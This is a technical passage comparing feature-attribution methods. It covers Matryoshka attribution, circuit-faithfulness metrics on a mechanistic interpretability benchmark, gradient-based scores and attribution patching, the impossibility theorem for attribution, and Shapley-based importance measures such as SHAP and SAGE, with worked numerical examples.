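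Partial replacement also helps with redundant components. In the earlier min(x1 + x2, 1) example, occlusion gives both x1 and x2 a score of 0. If we add a third component with no effect, a budget of 1 gives each component a mask value of 1/3 in the first training step. The output is then 0.67, and keeping more of x1 or x2 would raise it. With a learning rate of 1, their scores rise to 0.07 and the third falls to −0.15. A budget of 2 would change no scores in this step because the output would already be 1, so training needs some small budgets to find these components.

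### Measuring a ranking of components

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, tests how well a method finds the components that a language model uses for a task. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. The benchmark keeps the top k components, swaps the rest fully, and records D(k), the average logit of the right answer minus that of the contrasting answer. With N components in total:

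faithfulness at k = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(N) − D(0))

Suppose the difference between "is" and "are" is 4 in the unaltered network and −4 with everything swapped. A circuit with a difference of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/8 = 0.75. A circuit with a difference of 8 has a faithfulness of 1.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that favour the wrong answer.

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten subset sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components. Its main metric, CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. A second metric, CMD (integrated circuit-model distance), is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find components that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain everything the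 model does on a task, including its mistakes.

Arora and colleagues make two criticisms of CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, because sizes up to 10% cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit contains everything.

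They propose compactness as an additional metric. It replaces faithfulness with accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the right answer has the higher logit, and averages it over a logarithmic scale of sizes. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the components then counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. Two invented rankings show how much the choice matters. Suppose ranking A answers every pair correctly at all sizes, while ranking B gets every pair wrong up to 10% and every pair right from 20%:

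| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness up to 10% of components | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness at 20% and 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Faithfulness at 100% | 1 | 1 |
| CPR (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Compactness (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Ranking B has the better CPR even though its small circuits are useless. Compactness is based on accuracy, so it doesn't register changes too small to alter the answer. CMD can penalize a method for scoring a component correctly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method may correctly give a large negative score to a component that works against the right answer. Ranking by absolute size then puts that component in the circuit, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD.

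### Results on the benchmark

Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its average score for ranking connections was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. Incremental tuning would produce a much smaller gain. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three teams made notable gains in a competition on the same benchmark the year before by combining methods and adding regularisation.

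But a circuit that matched the full network at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full network does, because the ranking places components that oppose that answer last.

The training loss rewards this. Arora and colleagues tried other losses on ten tasks, ranking whole components. Average CPR was 1.67 with the usual loss, but 0.98 and 0.96 with two losses that reward staying close to the full network. Compactness was 0.52 with all three. A user who wants to explain the network's normal behaviour should therefore train with one of the latter two and disregard the CPR record.

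Arora and colleagues also compared the method with two earlier ways of learning masks. Both aim for one level of sparsity, meaning the share of components replaced, and add a penalty to the loss for keeping too many:

- Differentiable binary masking (DBM) divides each score by a temperature before applying the sigmoid. The temperature falls from 50 to 0.1 during training, so the mask value for a score of 2 would go from 0.51 to almost exactly 1.
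- Node Pruning adds random noise to the scores and stretches the sigmoid so that many mask values are exactly 0 or 1. Its penalty pulls the number of kept components towards a target.

These are averages over the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, using its validation data and ranking whole components:

| Method | Passes through the model per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
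| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| DBM | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Node Pruning | 3,000 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Swapping one component at a time | 63,000 to 144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path between the two inputs, and it nearly ties with Matryoshka attribution on compactness here. The CPR results are stable on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across three training runs with different random seeds, but the standard deviation was 0.43 on one set of difficult science questions. Training for ten times as long raised CPR to 2.30 and compactness to 0.50, so the method could still improve after 500 steps.

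### Separate masks for separate sizes

A single DBM or Node Pruning mask is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is trained for one size, while the benchmark tests ten. Arora and colleagues therefore trained each method six to nine times per task at different sparsities and used the most suitable mask at each test size. This took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution's lead in CPR on the test data shrank from 0.59 to 0.21 over DBM and from 0.44 to 0.21 over Node Pruning, so much of the original gap came from using one mask for every size.

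The separate masks did not have to be nested, so they can help check whether requiring nesting makes the results worse. For each pair of masks, Arora and colleagues calculated the share of the smaller set that also appeared in the larger one, which averaged 0.97 for DBM and 0.90 for Node Pruning. A random set of half the components would contain only about half of the smaller set.

Good subsets for these tasks therefore seem to be nearly nested, so using one ranking for every size should lose little. The evidence is indirect, because neither method is guaranteed to find the best subset of any size. With an average of 0.97, one component in 33 can also drop out as the set grows, and that component could be important. For Node Pruning on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, the figure was only 0.80.

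### Which budgets to train on

Integrated gradients does better on compactness for finer-grained features. Each cell in the table below gives compactness, with CPR in brackets. Sparse autoencoder features are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model.

| Features ranked | Integrated gradients | Matryoshka, uniform budgets | Matryoshka, log-uniform budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
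| Connections between components | 0.94 (1.6) | 0.83 (6.6) | 0.92 (6.3) |
| Single neurons | 0.60 (1.5) | 0.56 (6.2) | 0.62 (3.9) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 (1.2) | 0.47 (5.8) | 0.58 (3.7) |

The last two columns differ in how training draws k. Llama 3.1 has 1,057 components in this benchmark, so with uniform draws only about 1% of training steps use a k of ten or less. Only those steps directly test the top of the ranking. A log-uniform draw makes k = 1 ten times as likely as k = 10, and about a third of the steps then use a k of ten or less. For neurons and sparse autoencoder features, the learned ranking then overtook integrated gradients on compactness, but its CPR fell by more than a third.

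The budget distribution can determine which feature ranks first, like the weights on subset sizes in the earlier three-feature example. Anyone who reports a learned ranking should therefore state the budget distribution, and anyone who needs only a small circuit should train mostly on small budgets.

### Transfer to related tasks

A ranking trained on one set of inputs could reflect quirks of those inputs. To test this, Arora and colleagues used the ranking from each of several tasks in Llama 3.1 to choose components for each of the other tasks. Rankings transferred well between some related tasks, including subtraction, addition and a task about months. The rankings for these three tasks all placed the same two attention heads near the top, which earlier research on arithmetic in the same model had also identified. Rankings transferred better between tasks whose scores were more closely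 correlated.

This is reasonable evidence that the rankings capture something the tasks have in common, but it does not show that only the top components would work. If either of two heads is enough, one can still rank first on every task and the other far below it.

The direction of training matters for the same reason. By default, the method replaces the low-ranked components and rewards the original answer, so it finds components that are sufficient for that answer. Arora and colleagues also tried replacing the top-ranked components and rewarding the contrasting answer, which finds components that can change the output. Each version did better on the test that matched its training.

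### Requirements and sensitive settings

Unlike occlusion, Matryoshka attribution requires access to the network's internal values and derivatives, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. The learned scores also describe a whole task, so they cannot explain why the network handled one sentence differently from the rest.

Suitable pairs of inputs are easy to write for "key" and "keys" but harder for an open-ended request. One alternative is to replace components with zeros. Matryoshka attribution still performed well in tests that did this, but integrated-gradient methods performed much worse than before. Another alternative is to construct the second input from the first. Arora and colleagues did this for a photograph of a dog and a cat by replacing each of its 196 patches with that patch's average colour. Restoring the top-ranked 2% of patches was enough to make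 the correct dog breed the most probable label. However, they trained and tested on that one photograph, so the result shows only that the method runs on images.

Changing the replacement can change the ranking. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that circuit faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how researchers remove the other components. They conclude that the removal method partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. A high CPR with paired inputs therefore does not guarantee a high CPR with zeros.

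The optimiser, the rule that turns derivatives into score changes, also needs care. Adam, for example, divides each derivative by a running measure of its size plus a small constant ε. Suppose two components have derivatives of 0.001 and 0.0001 in the first step. With the usual ε of 0.00000001, both scores change by almost the same amount, but with an ε of 0.01, the first changes about nine times as much as the second.

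The usual ε works for ranking whole components, and only the learning rate needs tuning. But for single neurons, losing information about gradient size makes the ranking worse. Earlier experiments had identified neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 that help compute the answers to four arithmetic tasks. With the usual ε, the method found these neurons no better than a random ranking, but with the larger ε it matched or beat integrated gradients. Plain gradient descent, which keeps the gradient sizes, also found them.

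The details of the mask can also matter. Arora and colleagues tried a variant that used a hard mask in the forward run and passed the derivatives to the scores as if the mask weren't there. For one model and task, CPR fell to 0.25, the level of a random ranking. For ranking connections, however, a hard mask combined with the soft mask's derivatives did slightly better than the standard method (6.9 against 6.6). A user with a new model should therefore try several settings on validation data and compare the result with a baseline that takes little compute, such as integrated gradients.

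The method also extends to weight differences between two checkpoints of a model, where the mask sets how much of each weight change to apply.

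## Comparison with gradient-based attribution

Gradient methods score every feature at once from the model's derivatives, so they take far less computation than replacing features one by one. The two kinds of score differ mostly because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to a feature, while replacing the feature is usually a large change.

### Three gradient scores

The plain gradient is the derivative of the output f with respect to feature i at the input x. It depends on the feature's units, so the gradient for a temperature in Fahrenheit is 5/9 of the gradient for the same temperature in Celsius. The other two scores avoid this by multiplying by the feature's difference from a baseline b:

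gradient × input = (x_i − b_i) × derivative at x

integrated gradients = (x_i − b_i) × average derivative along the straight line from b to x

The integrated gradients of all the features add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Software approximates the average with a limited number of points on the line, often 5 to 30.

One backward pass through a neural network gives the derivatives of its output with respect to every feature. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, gradient × input takes one forward and one backward pass, while replacing each pixel separately takes 50,176 forward passes. Integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass for each point sampled on the path from the baseline to the input. Gradient methods save computation only for models with useful derivatives. A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

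The baseline has the same role as a replacement rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data and blurred images among the usual choices. A pixel that equals its baseline scores 0 under gradient × input and integrated gradients, just as a black patch scores 0 when it is replaced with black.

### Where gradients and replacements agree

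In a linear model, the derivative for a feature is its coefficient w, whatever the input. Replacing the feature by its baseline lowers the output by w·(x_i − b_i), which is gradient × input. Integrated gradients gives the same number because the derivative is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is the value from another row, this is also the change that shuffling makes to the prediction. Squaring this change and averaging over pairs of rows gives the rule for linear models, 2 × coefficient² × variance.

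The three scores separate once the model bends or its features interact. These are the scores for x1 at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for both features:

| Function | Replace x1 alone | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1² + x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x1·x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(x1 + x2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row, gradient × input is too high because the curve is steeper at 1 than it is between the baseline and 1. In the third row, replacing either feature removes the whole product, so each feature gets a replacement score of 1, while integrated gradients divides the product between them.

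The last row is the redundancy example from earlier, which both the single replacement and the gradient miss. Along the line from (0, 0), the output rises with both features until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. The average derivative for each feature is therefore 0.5, so integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5.

A distant threshold causes the opposite problem. Suppose an alarm's output is 0 up to 30 °C, rises steadily to 1 at 31 °C and stays there. At 20 °C the gradient is zero, but replacing the temperature with 35 °C would set off the alarm. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 35 °C should give 0 − 1 = −1. With five evenly spaced points, no point falls on the slope and the score is 0. With ten, one point does and the score is −1.5. Using more points fixes this but requires more passes.

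### Attribution patching

Researchers who study language models use gradients to estimate interchange interventions, the swaps that give a component its value from a second input. They call the real swap activation patching and the estimate attribution patching:

estimated effect = (value on first input − value on second input) × derivative at first input

For a component with many numbers, the method adds up the products. As Arora and colleagues point out, this is gradient × input with the second input as the baseline. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together, while swapping the heads and blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 156 extra forward passes.

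The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on connections between components and found an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which suggests the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, although random errors in the estimates would also flatten the slope. For one outlying connection, the researchers traced the effect as they moved gradually towards the second input. The effect levelled off, as the alarm does above 31 °C, so the initial slope did overstate it in that case.

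*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network. It treats certain quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the divisor that a normalisation layer uses to rescale its input, so that those parts of the network behave linearly. It requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

The evaluation of RelP used 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". For each pair, it compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the results of real swaps. RelP improved most on attribution patching in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, and in the MLP blocks, which process each token's representation separately. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real swaps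 was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a swap, not to the swapped component's own curvature. Across three model families, the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

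Their correction adds the second-order term of a Taylor series, which uses the curvature of the output in the direction of the swap. Suppose moving a component a fraction t of the way to its second value lowers the output by 3t − 1.5t² + 0.5t³. The full swap lowers it by 2:

| Estimate | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 1 |
| With the second-order term | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second-order term, two half-steps | 1.875 | −0.125 |

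Splitting the swap into K steps divides the bound on the remaining error by K². One corrected estimate takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size or larger.

The second-order term can also be used to check the first estimate. Dividing the size of the term by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score, here 1.5/3 = 0.5. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest screening every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. However, both terms come from derivatives at the starting point. For the alarm at 20 °C, both are zero, so this check cannot detect the threshold ahead.

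Real swaps can catch such cases. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors follow patterns. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many components' errors also had the same sign. Their method uses this as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
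2. Swap a small sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, and record each error.
3. Add the median error to the estimates for the components outside the sample.
4. Spend the remaining budget on real swaps for the components with the largest estimates.

This correction adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate. For single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 swaps per layer, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time only on the largest estimates. It does little to improve a ranking, because the unmeasured components stay in the same order and can only move relative to the swapped ones.

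A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts on the same task, so it can change their ranking. On prompts that ask for a fact, it reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the same measurements directly as the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse. Zhang and colleagues project that learning the correction becomes worthwhile within a few thousand prompts, so it suits long analyses better than a quick analysis of one sentence.

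### Accurate estimates do not guarantee a good ranking

The circuit benchmark described earlier instead tests whether the top-ranked components work together when the others are swapped. The table below adds more gradient methods to the earlier averages from Arora and colleagues.

| Method | Backward passes per input pair | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
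| RelP | 1 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Real swaps, one at a time | 0 | 1.15 | 0.41 |

AttnLRP is related to RelP but also passes credit through the attention weights. Expected gradients takes the derivative at one random point on the line between each pair of inputs and averages over pairs. It matches integrated gradients with 10 or 30 points while using a fraction of the computation, so it is a sensible default when there are many pairs.

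The correlation studies use real swaps as the standard for evaluating gradient estimates, yet several gradient methods outperform real swaps here. Redundancy is a likely reason. Swapping one head at a time gives no credit to two interchangeable heads, but a method that averages gradients along a path can credit both, as in the min(x1 + x2, 1) example.

RelP's result is more surprising because its ranking for GPT-2 small scored 0.25 on the task with Ben and Anna, no better than random, even though its estimates for that model's MLP blocks had closely followed the real swaps. Restoring the derivatives through the attention weights raised the score to 1.41. Treating those weights as constants gives no credit to components that work by directing a head's attention, and this task evidently depends on such components. But the same change left the score at 0.25 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so treating the weights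 as constants is not the whole explanation.

Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings themselves. The weak gradient methods' rankings differed from Matryoshka attribution's mainly on MLP blocks, and much less on attention heads. The stronger methods, including AttnLRP, expected gradients and real swaps, gave rankings closer to Matryoshka attribution's. This fits the finding that attribution patching is least reliable for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A user limited to attribution patching should therefore check the MLP blocks with real swaps first. GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP blocks, so this adds 12 forward passes per pair.

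### The first training step of Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution starts out as a gradient method. Arora and colleagues prove that its first training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. The argument is short:

1. All N scores start at 0, so a budget k gives every component the same mask value, t = k/N.
2. Each component's effect is the derivative of the output with respect to its mask value. This is a gradient × input score, computed in a network where every component is partly replaced.
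3. With plain gradient descent, each score changes by the learning rate times t(1 − t) times the component's effect minus the average effect.
4. When every budget is equally likely, averaging over k is nearly the same as averaging over t from 0 to 1.

The average of t(1 − t) over that range is 1/6, so the result is:

expected first score = (learning rate / 6) × (weighted integrated gradients − their average over components)

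The weight, 6t(1 − t), is 1.5 halfway along the path, 0.54 at t = 0.1 and zero at both ends, so networks with half their components replaced count most. The result is called centred integrated gradients because the average is subtracted. The formula assumes that training maximises the output, as with a logit difference. The path differs slightly from the usual one because each component's value changes as the components before it are replaced.

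In the min(x1 + x2, 1) example with a useless third component, the effects of x1 and x2 are 1 while t is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so their weighted integrated gradients are 0.5 each, and the third component's is 0. Subtracting the average of 0.33 and dividing by 6 gives estimates of 0.028, 0.028 and −0.056. The exact averages over budgets 1 and 2 are 0.037, 0.037 and −0.074. These have the same order and proportions as the estimates, and the difference in size shrinks as the number of components grows.

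Other budget distributions change the weight. Log-uniform budgets give a weight of 2(1 − t), which emphasises networks with most components replaced. The result does not hold for the Adam optimiser with its usual small ε, because the first step then depends only on how often each effect is above or below average along the path.

After the first step, the components no longer share one mask value, so training measures each component's effect while higher-ranked components are mostly kept and lower-ranked ones are mostly replaced. This is much closer to the benchmark's test than a path that replaces all components equally.

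Arora and colleagues measured the benefit of the learning by running a version without it. That version's CPR was 1.33, close to the 1.30 of integrated gradients, while the full method reached 2.06. Compactness barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.48. The later steps therefore seem to help mostly by moving components that oppose the answer to the bottom of the ranking, which raises CPR. They seem to add little to the search for a small circuit that gives the right answer.

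### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of scores can fail completely at a common use, which is predicting how the output responds when one feature changes a little. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
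- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness, which means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline. Suppose two loan models use only income, and both give an approval probability of 0.6 at an income of 50 and 0.2 at the baseline income of 0. Around 50, the first model's probability rises with income and the second's falls. Income is the only feature, so its score is 0.4 in both models, and the score doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant.

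The general proof builds such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them the scores reveal the local behaviour.

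Under these assumptions, no test based only on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing:

guaranteed true-positive rate ≤ worst-case false-positive rate

The theorem applies only to methods with these two properties, when they are used to answer a local question and judged on the worst model in the class. It does not cover the plain gradient, which answers that question correctly for small enough changes. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

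The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

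The proposed remedy is to define the question and test it directly by running the model on many changed inputs. In one example, the question is whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

A learned ordering is not covered by the theorem because it has neither property. Only the differences between Matryoshka scores matter, so their sum need not match the change in output. Linearity fails because a component on its own always receives a mask value equal to the budget, so its score stays at 0. If linearity held, every score would have to be 0.

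That exemption alone does little to support the method. Occlusion is not complete either, since its two scores in the min(x1 + x2, 1) example add up to 0 instead of 1, yet it gives both loan models the same score of 0.4. Arora and colleagues argue more persuasively that their method does what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, because the user chooses a loss and training optimises it directly. This argument is convincing for deciding which components to keep. It does not show that the method reliably predicts the effect of slightly increasing one component, because the training loss never measures that effect.

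*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) when features are collinear. For example, if one good model uses only the first of the twin thermometers and another uses only the second, a ranking faithful to each model must change between them. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the two thermometers tied.

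## Comparison with Shapley values

Removing one feature from the full set measures what it adds when all the others are present, while testing it alone measures what it adds without them. A Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over these two cases and all the cases in between. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

### An average over orders

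Start with an empty set and add the features one at a time in a random order. Each feature earns the rise in u, the value of the kept set, at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders. As a formula for p features:

Shapley value of j = sum over all sets S without j of weight(S) × (u(S with j) − u(S))

weight(S) = |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features each have weight 1/3, and each set of one other feature has weight 1/6.

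For the output x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, there are only two orders:

| Order | Earned by x1 | Earned by x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a model that needs both features, single removals give each feature a score of 1, which adds up to 2 although there is only 1 to share. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. In the min(x1 + x2, 1) example, where either feature is enough, single removals give both features 0, and the Shapley values are again 0.5 each. The Shapley values have the right total in both cases, but they are the same for a model that needs both features and a model that needs only one of the two.

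Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- *Linearity*: if u is the sum of two value functions, each score is the sum of the scores for the two functions.

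Efficiency is the same property as completeness, which integrated gradients also have, but methods that share this property can still give different attributions. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1, which is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each.

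In their 2023 paper *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that Shapley's rules for sharing earnings suit statistical models. They see no clear reason why a feature's importance should depend on every possible submodel, or why scores should add up when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, while a refitting score of 7.2 is a rise in error of that amount.

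### SHAP divides a prediction, SAGE divides performance

SHAP applies the formula to the prediction for one row. Its u(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the row and the others vary, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the formula to a whole dataset. Its u(S) is how much the model reduces average loss, compared with a constant prediction, when it has only the features in S.

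In the four-row table from earlier, the model 2·x1 + x2 has an average prediction of 5.5 and predicts 9 for the fourth row, where x1 is 4 and x2 is 1. If SHAP fills in absent features with draws from their own columns, it divides the difference of 3.5 into 3 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. In the first row, the scores are −3 and −0.5. Each feature's SHAP values average zero over the table, so analysts who want a global ranking usually average their absolute values, which gives 2 and 0.5. SAGE divides the target's variance of 6.25 into 5.5 and 0.75. SHAP doesn't use the targets, so its scores for this model would be the same even if every target were wrong.

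Both methods have a marginal and a conditional version. The marginal version draws values for the absent features independently of the kept ones, as shuffling does, while the conditional version draws them from their distribution given the kept features' values.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

In the correlated pair from earlier, y = x1 + x2 and the correlation is 0.9. On its own, x1 explains 3.61 of the target's variance of 3.8, and it adds 0.19 when x2 is already present. Its conditional SAGE value is therefore (3.61 + 0.19)/2 = 1.9, and x2 has the same value. The marginal version also gives 1.9 each, because the two features are interchangeable and their values must sum to 3.8.

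The versions separate if y = x1 and the model ignores x2:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional resampling | 0.38 | 0 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 0 |
| Marginal SAGE | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.595 | 0.405 |

On its own, x2 explains 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance, and it adds nothing once x1 is present. Averaging these two contributions gives a Shapley value of 0.405. Under marginal SAGE, x2 gets 0 because the model's predictions never depend on it.

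Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, regard scores like 0.405 as false discoveries. Under the minimal axiom they propose, a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature and the target are independent given all the other features. In a simulation with ten features, conditional SAGE and two scores based on each feature's value alone gave importance to an irrelevant feature. The other methods, including marginal SAGE, shuffling and refitting, gave that feature about zero importance.

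On the bicycle data, the same three scores gave importance to the year and the others did not. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that the year is unimportant. But the table that Ewald and colleagues describe includes the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If that column was present, the year was redundant but could still be informative on its own.

Whether x2 should receive a non-zero score depends on what the score is for. Someone who could no longer measure x1 would want to know that x2 explains 81% of the variance. Ewald and colleagues prove that, with the best possible model, a non-zero conditional SAGE value means that the feature and the target are dependent given at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set. That is true of x2 but weak, because it does not identify the set. An analyst who wants to know what a fixed model uses, or which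 measurements to drop, needs one of the scores that are zero for x2.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also argue that researchers should classify scores by what they estimate, not by how they compute it. Refitting and conditional resampling belong together because their scores differ only by the factor of two explained earlier. The two versions of SAGE look alike but estimate different quantities. Their names are also confusing, because the marginal version is the one that ignores a feature that adds nothing to the others.

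They extend this argument to permutation importance, which Ewald and colleagues link to unconditional dependence. The best possible predictor does not use a feature that adds nothing, so shuffling that feature cannot change its error, and in this sense training has already removed the redundant features. The argument is correct for the best predictor, but a fitted model may still use redundant features. Hooker and colleagues' forests used x2 when only x1 mattered, and Wolock and colleagues found that more data did not clearly help at a correlation of 0.9.

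Their theorem for marginal SAGE is too strong. An unused feature does get a value of zero, but a useful feature can too. Suppose y = 0.5·x1 + x2, the features have variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5. With only x1, the model predicts 0.5·x1 and has an error of 1, compared with 0.75 for a constant prediction, so x1 contributes −0.25 when it is added first. It contributes 0.25 when it is added second, so its marginal SAGE value, the average of the two, is 0. Yet refitting without x1 would raise the error by 0.19. Marginal SAGE values can also be negative, as they were for most features of a linear model in a simulation by Ewald and colleagues.

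### A house with a score of 448

The marginal version avoids giving credit to unused features, but it has the same weakness as shuffling because it evaluates the model on feature combinations that never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues computed SHAP values for their Boston housing regression, in which shuffling had already inflated several scores. For house 63, which had a market value of 8.8 thousand dollars and a predicted value of 6.0 thousand, the SHAP value for the property tax rate was 448.

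To find the cause, they plotted every prediction used to compute this score. Many were far outside the range of real prices, and one was about −1,000, or minus one million dollars. For access to highways, the SHAP values ranged from about −400 to just below 10. The efficiency axiom does not rule out such extreme scores because it constrains only their sum. For house 63, the scores should add up to the predicted price minus the average price of about 22.5, which is roughly −16.5. A score of 448 satisfies the axiom if the other scores add up to about −464.

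Borgonovo and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest on the same data, and extrapolation had little effect on the SHAP values of either model. The problem therefore depends on how the model behaves away from the data, as it does for permutation importance. A SHAP value many times larger than any plausible prediction is a clear warning, but smaller distortions would be easy to miss.

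Conditional draws avoid the impossible houses but again give credit to features the model doesn't use. They are also harder to produce than the draws for conditional importance, because conditional SHAP and SAGE require sampling every possible group of absent features given the rest, rather than one feature given all the others.

### Exponential cost and the sampling estimator

An exact calculation needs u(S) for all 2^p sets. Some types of model allow exact shortcuts. For the rest, software samples the orders. The package by Burk and colleagues estimates SAGE as follows:

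1. Compute the value of the empty set.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Add the features in that order, compute u after each addition, and record what each feature earns.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each feature's earnings.

With m orders, this takes 1 + p × m evaluations. For 12 features and 100 orders, that is 1,201, compared with 4,096 for the exact calculation. For 50 features, it is 5,001, compared with about 10¹⁵. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) describes a similar algorithm that stores the value of each set to avoid recomputing it.

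Each SAGE evaluation requires many predictions because SAGE averages the model's output over draws for the absent features. With 200 test rows and 50 draws per row, one evaluation takes 10,000 predictions, and the 1,201 evaluations take about 12 million. Permutation importance with 30 shuffles takes 72,200 predictions on the same rows.

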